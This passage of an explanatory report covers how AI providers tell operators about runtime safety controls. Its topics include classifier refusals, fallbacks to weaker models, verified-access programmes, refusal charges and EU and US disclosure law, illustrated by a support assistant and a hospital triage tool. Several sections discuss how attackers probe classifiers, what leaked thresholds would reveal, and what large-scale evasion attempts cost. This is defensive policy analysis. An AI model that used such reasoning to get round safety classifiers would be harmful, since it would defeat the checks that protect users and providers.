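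Operators can already count their own refusals by category, so a provider's report is most useful for facts that only the provider knows, such as the date a classifier changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives 6 August 2026 as the date of an update to the biology classifier on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. An operator whose biology refusals fell that week could see the likely reason, and one that used the same model through Amazon would know not to expect the change yet. An attacker would learn very little from the date about which requests now pass.

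All these reports come too late for urgent faults. If the assistant stops answering on Tuesday morning, a report at the end of the month won't help. The signal that a control acted has to arrive with the response, but the explanation can come later.

### Verified organisations

A provider can take more risks with an operator whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it now calls Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as a way to reduce refusals on some general models for verified defensive work, such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and stronger verification, and adds specialised models for tasks such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses.

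OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI ties API access to a specific project that the organisation uses only internally.

In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work is affected by its safeguards to apply for adjusted ones. It has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The life-sciences programme covers internal research and development, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Some models are available only to verified organisations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2.

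Both companies mainly offer verified customers fewer refusals rather than explanations of the remaining ones. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak doesn't mention fuller explanations. Fewer refusals may be enough for a security team, because a request that goes through needs no explanation. But approved customers still get some refusals, and on several of OpenAI's newest models Blue customers get the standard safeguards.

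Verified customers also need to know which safeguards applied to a request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a customer approved for Red gets the standard safeguards if their program leaves out one setting. OpenAI warns that an ordinary answer doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. An engineer who sees a refusal may blame the classifier when the cause is the missing setting. If every response included the access tier that applied, the engineer could find the mistake at once, and an attacker would learn nothing about the threshold.

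Providers could use the same checks to decide who may see matching text or scores, but this might be riskier than reducing refusals. A provider can close the project of a verified customer that abuses its access, but it can't take back a leaked explanation of what the classifier misses, which people can then use on every other account. A safer option is to review wrong refusals with the customer they affected and explain the cause of each mistake after correcting it.

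Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose holders then had to reapply. Applicants who fail can't learn from support which check they failed, so the programme has its own hidden rules. People can also get into restricted systems without authorisation. Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026) mentions unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos systems through a third party's environment.

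The software company couldn't use Daybreak for its support assistant, because OpenAI forbids customers to use it for customer-facing products. The company's security team could apply to use it for a separate internal project. OpenAI also has a partner programme for companies that want to build its cybersecurity abilities into products for their customers, but it works with those partners on safeguards before launch, which is a lot of effort for a company that wants its assistant to read error logs.

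Identity checks can establish degrees of trust instead of a yes or no. Anthropic writes that it is starting to use "account trust signals" to reduce wrong blocks. If an established account gets more leeway than a new one, what an attacker learns on a new account may not apply to other accounts. But honest operators would find it harder to compare results, because the same error log could be allowed for one company and blocked for another.

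### Restricting one user instead of everyone

Identifiers for end users let the provider act against one person and tell the operator who it was, though they don't explain a refusal. OpenAI already uses them to avoid cutting off a whole organisation.

On 20 October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles for a similar purpose, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The profiles are meant for companies that run platforms or resell access. Anthropic's *User Profiles* explains that a profile can represent an end user or another company that the operator serves. Since 21 October, operators have been able to look up whether Anthropic has restricted or banned a profile. They can also ask for access to automatic notices sent when a restriction begins and ends.

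Suppose the software company has 2,000 customers and one of them keeps asking for malware. If the provider has a profile for each customer, it can block only that customer, and the company receives a notice it can compare with the customer's history. If the company's server sends the same identifier for everyone, perhaps because a developer copied it from a test, the provider sees a single suspicious user and may block all 2,000 customers.

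An attacker learns little from the notice, because a person who has lost access will soon find out anyway. But the identifiers are only as reliable as the operator, because Anthropic doesn't verify the details that operators enter about their customers. A dishonest operator could invent hundreds of customers and spread suspicious requests among them, and an honest one may not notice that a banned customer has returned with a new email address. Providers therefore still need to look for patterns across a whole organisation.

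Anthropic has also built a way for operators to send customers to its Verification Portal and see whether each result is active, pending or rejected. This could let the provider check a person directly instead of relying on the operator's word.

### Charging for refusals

Providers can also make probing cost money. Bricken and colleagues explained on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, that the company had stopped charging for refusals that arrived before any output. An attacker could then test the classifier for free, up to the account's rate limits. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals in three categories: biology, work on competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

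Anthropic says it charges for early refusals in three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for early refusals in cybersecurity, in `general_harms` or without a named category. If a refusal arrives after the answer has begun, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial output in every category.

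The charge is the model's normal input price, which is set per token (a short piece of text). If an attacker sends 10,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each and the classifier refuses them all, the attacker pays for 10 million tokens. This costs $100 with Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 per million tokens, and $80 with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at $8 per million. The table also lists two cheaper models from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

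| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of 10,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $20 |

Each refusal on Fable 5.2 costs less than one cent. Someone who tries 20 times to get a single dangerous answer pays 16 cents, which will not stop anyone. An amateur who runs 10,000 attempts every night would pay about $2,400 a month and might give up. A company that wants to copy the model could make a million failed attempts for $8,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a model. People who use stolen API keys pay nothing, because the keys' owners get the bill.

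The charge probably works best against cheap, automated probing, and it makes little difference to attackers who are well funded or need only a few attempts. It may also help that a paying account leaves a billing record.

Honest users also pay for refusals, and may pay more for each one because the charge depends on the request's length. An attacker can probe the classifier with short requests, while a researcher may need to include a whole paper. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens. On Fable 5.2, one refused request with such a paper costs $1, before any discount for text the system has already stored. Eighty such refusals cost $80, as much as the attacker's 10,000 attempts. If the request falls back to another model, the researcher also pays for that model's answer.

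A low rate of false positives doesn't rule this out. The biology safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 are designed to catch a large fraction of what Anthropic calls dual-use requests, which could serve either good or harmful purposes. Anthropic advises against using these models for professional biology research. A refused question from a vaccine laboratory may therefore count as a correct refusal, even though the laboratory goes without an answer. The text that triggers the refusal may also come from a file or search result that nobody at the laboratory wrote.

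The company running the support assistant would pay nothing for the refused error log, because that refusal is in the cybersecurity category. It would pay if the assistant's system prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning and the classifier refused every question. At 100,000 questions a month and 1,000 tokens each, a day of these refusals would cost about $27, or $107 if the application retried each one three times. The company would probably care more about the 3,300 customers without an answer, but an unexpected charge might be the first sign that something is wrong.

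### A disclosure policy for the support assistant

The table shows a possible policy for the software company's assistant. An ordinary operator is any company with an API account, and a verified operator is one whose identity and work the provider has checked. The auditor is an outside examiner who is bound by confidentiality and doesn't build products on the model.

| Information | End user | Ordinary operator | Verified operator | Auditor |
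|---|---|---|---|---|
| A control stopped the answer | At once, in general words | At once | At once | For sampled requests |
| Another model answered | At once, in a short notice | At once, with the model's name | At once, with the model's name | For sampled requests |
| Reference | A random number | The same number, with the time and request ID | The same number, with the time and request ID | Request IDs |
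| Policy area | No | At once | At once | Yes |
| Common causes of false positives | Practical help from support staff | Published advice | Published advice and a review of its own cases | The evidence behind the advice |
| Dates of classifier changes | No | Published | Published | Full history |
| Text that triggered the control | No | No | For confirmed mistakes, after correction | For sampled requests |
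| Scores and thresholds | No | No | No | Yes, on the provider's systems |
| Restriction of an account | Their own, with a way to appeal | Its own and each affected customer's | Its own and each affected customer's | Totals and sampled cases |
| Error rates | Published totals | Published by category | Published by category, with its own confirmed mistakes | The data and the method |

Under this policy, the case of the pasted error log can be handled without a score. The customer learns that a safety check stopped the answer, so they don't keep trying as if the service were down. They get a reference number and are put in touch with a human colleague. The support agent finds the cybersecurity category and sees that the log is harmless. An engineer reads the published advice about encoded strings and removes the commit hashes from future logs.

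The ordinary operator's column matters most for security because an attacker can read everything in it. It includes the policy area because this helps an honest operator more than an attacker. It leaves out the text that triggered the control. The software company would find that text useful, but the provider would have to show such text to everyone with an account.

The verified column includes explanations of confirmed mistakes, which OpenAI's overview of Daybreak does not offer. It still excludes scores and thresholds because a verified company could leak them. If the software company built a separate tool for its own security staff, it could apply for the verified level for that tool and keep the assistant at the ordinary level.

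The auditor can see the thresholds so that someone other than the provider can check the published error rates. The auditor has to choose requests at random from all traffic, including requests that passed, because a provider that picked the examples could leave out its worst mistakes. The auditor should examine the requests on the provider's systems without taking copies, and publish only totals. A leak is still possible, but the provider would have to trust only a few named people instead of everyone who can open an account.

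## What does the law require operators to be told?

As of December 2026, no EU or US law appears to require a model's provider to tell an operator each time a runtime safety control acts, so a provider that did this would be acting mostly by choice. The closest rules are in the EU's AI Act, but the most relevant ones don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Who is who under the AI Act

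Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that helps nurses decide which emergency patients to treat first. A medical software firm, the vendor, built the assistant and sells it under its own name. The assistant runs on a model that a third company hosts.

The Act defines these roles differently from the AI companies' own documents. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definitions. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The hospital is therefore the deployer, and there are two providers, one for the model and one for the assistant. In the Act, "operator" covers all three, along with importers and distributors.

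The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these by use, including systems that triage emergency patients. A support assistant that answers questions about failed updates is very unlikely to be high-risk, so the rules on logs and instructions would not help its operator.

### Logs, instructions and human oversight

*Article 12* of the amended Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is sold, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the vendor of a triage assistant must work out for itself which events are relevant.

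*Article 13* requires instructions for the deployer that include the accuracy the provider measured in testing and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A fallback to a weaker model could foreseeably affect accuracy, so the vendor would probably have to mention in the instructions that it can happen. That would give the hospital only level 1 of the five levels of visibility.

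Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A nurse who doesn't know that another model has taken over will find it harder to do any of this, but the article doesn't mention notifying overseers of such a change.

The rules on keeping logs don't cover every relevant record. According to DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, a copy of the official text, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". *Article 26* puts the same duty, with the same limit, on the deployer. If the model's provider runs the classifier, neither the vendor nor the hospital controls the classifier's records. Article 19 doesn't require the model's provider to keep them either, because that company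 isn't the provider of the high-risk system. It could delete them after a week, and a doctor who asked about a strange ranking a month later might find no record of the fallback.

None of these articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product safety laws in Annex I.

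### What providers of general-purpose models owe

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025), and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* summarises the most relevant duty, Article 53(1)(b), which requires a model's provider to give companies that want to build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act.

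*Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the documentation. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. The annex covers the model in general and doesn't mention runtime controls, classifier error rates, or notices about individual requests.

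The annex sets only a minimum, so an operator can argue that the general duty goes further. If a provider often sends medical questions to a weaker model, an operator who doesn't know this can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations. In the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the European Commission (2025) writes that providers may need to take market and technological developments into account so that their information keeps serving its purpose. This supports documenting fallbacks in general, but hardly supports requiring a notice for each request.

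Article 53 also protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. In EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A classifier's threshold and training examples could meet that test. The name of the model that answered a customer's own request seems much less likely to meet it. The protection therefore gives providers a reason to withhold scores and rules, but only a weak reason to hide that a control acted.

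### Is there a duty to report each firing?

The AI Act doesn't expressly create a duty to tell operators about runtime safety controls, but from December 2027 it may create an indirect one for some controls on high-risk systems. This is an interpretation, since the rules don't apply yet and no authority has enforced them.

Under Article 12, the assistant should be able to record when a control replaces the model behind a triage decision, because that event seems relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. The vendor can record it only if the model's provider sends a signal. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added suppliers of an "AI model" to that provision and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of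 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The agreement would then require the model's provider to send the signal.

A provider could argue that Article 12 only requires the system to be able to log relevant events and lets the vendor choose which ones, and that listing possible fallbacks in the documentation is enough. This argument is reasonable for a control that only adds a label, but weaker for a fallback, because the vendor measured the assistant's accuracy with one model and a different model ranked the patient. The Commission has to issue guidelines on these articles, which may settle the question.

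From 2 December 2026, under the Digital Omnibus, the Act also bans certain systems that can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters as examples. A provider may therefore need these controls to sell its system lawfully, but the ban doesn't require it to tell the operator when one blocks a request.

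### EU rules on reasons for restrictions

Two older EU laws require reasons for individual decisions, which is closer to what an operator would want. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. If such a service removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the service applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can contest the decision.

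The service does not have to give a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive commercial material sent in high volume, or if it acted on an order from an authority. With the spam exception, lawmakers accepted less transparency towards people who manipulate a service on a large scale, but they made no general exception for users who might learn from the explanation.

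Article 17 probably does not apply to an AI programming interface (API), because an API that reads a prompt and returns an answer does much more than store information. A provider that also stores the operator's files or conversations is doing some hosting. If it suspended the account because of what those files contained, the operator would have a fair argument for a statement of reasons. The argument is weaker for a fallback, which leaves the stored text untouched. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus envisages AI systems that qualify as very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act, but that passage concerns who supervises such services and does not settle the status of APIs.

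The other law is the platform-to-business regulation of 2019. Article 4 requires an online intermediation service, such as a marketplace or an app store, to give a business user reasons when it restricts or suspends that user's offers. If it stops serving the user altogether, it normally has to give reasons at least 30 days in advance. Exceptions apply when the user has repeatedly breached the platform's terms or the law bars the platform from giving reasons.

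The regulation covers services that help businesses reach consumers and sell to them. A provider that sells a company API access to a model doesn't connect that company with consumers, so Article 4 doesn't apply to ordinary API use. It might apply if a provider removed another company's assistant from its own store.

The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation through a separate law, also called the Digital Omnibus. Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation* explains that other rules have absorbed part of the regulation's function. Repeal is complicated by the Digital Markets Act's reliance on the regulation's definitions, as Göhsl (2026) notes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* shows that the proposal was still in committee drafts in June 2026. Article 4 continues to apply until a repeal takes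 effect.

### The United States and providers' contracts

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and no state law in force appears to require notices to operators about individual controls. The closest is probably California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and information about new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Operators can read what developers publish, but the law gives them no right to learn what happened to their own requests.

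General law may help operators in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the Commission could argue that a provider broke it by advertising and charging for one model while secretly supplying a weaker one. A provider that had described possible fallbacks in its documentation would have a better defence. US law already requires companies to give reasons for individual decisions in some narrower settings, such as when a lender refuses credit.

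The contract is the remaining way for an operator to secure this information. Providers' published notice and appeal procedures, such as OpenAI's warning emails, mostly cover restricted accounts and don't promise an explanation for each refusal or delay. These procedures appear in technical documentation, which a provider can change more easily than a signed contract. Anthropic changed both its refusal fields and its charges for refusals during 2026. An operator that depends on a certain field, such as the name of the model that answered, would be safer with a contract clause that guarantees it.

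The table compares these rules for a single request that a control sends to a weaker model.

| Rule | Who informs whom | In force in December 2026? | Does it cover the rerouted request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | The maker of a high-risk system informs the deployer | No | Probably, if the reroute can affect the output |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | A supplier informs the maker of a high-risk system | No | If the written agreement covers it |
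| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | A model's provider informs companies that build on it | Yes | Only through general documentation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service informs its user | Yes | Probably not |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 4 | A marketplace informs a business user | Until a repeal takes effect | No |
| California's frontier AI law | A developer informs the public and the state | Yes | No |

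### The international standard on logging

Article 12 mostly leaves open what a log should contain, which a technical standard could settle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have developed one, ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system.

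Voting on the draft standard ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By June 2026 ISO listed the standard as "under publication", meaning it was in final production steps that take up to seven weeks. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the standard 2026 but lists the European version as a final draft.

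The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 matters because, under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 24970 doesn't bind anyone by itself. It may give the vendor and the model's provider a common format for their written agreement, though the provider would still have to agree to send the data.

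### The hospital's triage assistant

A nurse records that a farm worker has collapsed after spilling pesticide on his clothes. The model provider's classifier wrongly flags the request as a question about weapons because of the chemical names, and sends it to a weaker model. That model ranks the man's case as less urgent than it is, and the assistant displays the ranking as usual.

In December 2026, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to tell the hospital. The model's provider must give the vendor general documentation, but the vendor's duties towards the hospital haven't started. If the assistant counts as a medical device, EU medical device law already applies, and the vendor must report serious incidents it learns of, though it may not learn of this one. A service like Anthropic's names the substitute model in the response, so the vendor could know about the switch and fail to pass the name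 on. If the control is hidden, neither the vendor nor the nurse would know about the switch.

The assistant's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the usual model ranks 95% of patients correctly, the weaker one ranks 88% correctly, and 1% of requests go to the weaker one. Overall accuracy is then 94.93%, so the 95% in the vendor's instructions still looks right. But the weaker model ranks 12% of the rerouted patients wrongly, compared with 5% for the usual model. Many of the rerouted patients may be poisoning cases, because those are the ones the classifier is likely to flag.

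From 2 December 2027, the hospital would be in a stronger position, because the vendor's instructions should cover the possible fallback and, on the reading above, the assistant should be able to log each fallback. The hospital would have to monitor the assistant, and if it had reason to think the assistant presented a risk, it would have to inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. If a patient died or suffered serious harm, it would have to report the incident immediately. The hospital would struggle to meet these duties if it couldn't see when a fallback had happened.

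The deadline is uncertain if the assistant is also a medical device. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of products with the later deadline, August 2028, while emergency triage is in the group with the earlier one. Preparing for the earlier date is safer. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product safety law can replace parts of the AI Act, which may change the vendor's duties again.

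The Act covers assistants already on the market before the rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could keep using an unchanged older assistant without ever coming under the rules.

If the hospital has no vendor and turns a general chatbot into a triage tool itself, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, and it takes on the duties to log and document. The chatbot's maker would normally have to tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, but not if the maker had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have to rely on a written agreement under Article 25(4), which the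 maker may be unwilling to sign for a use it has ruled out.
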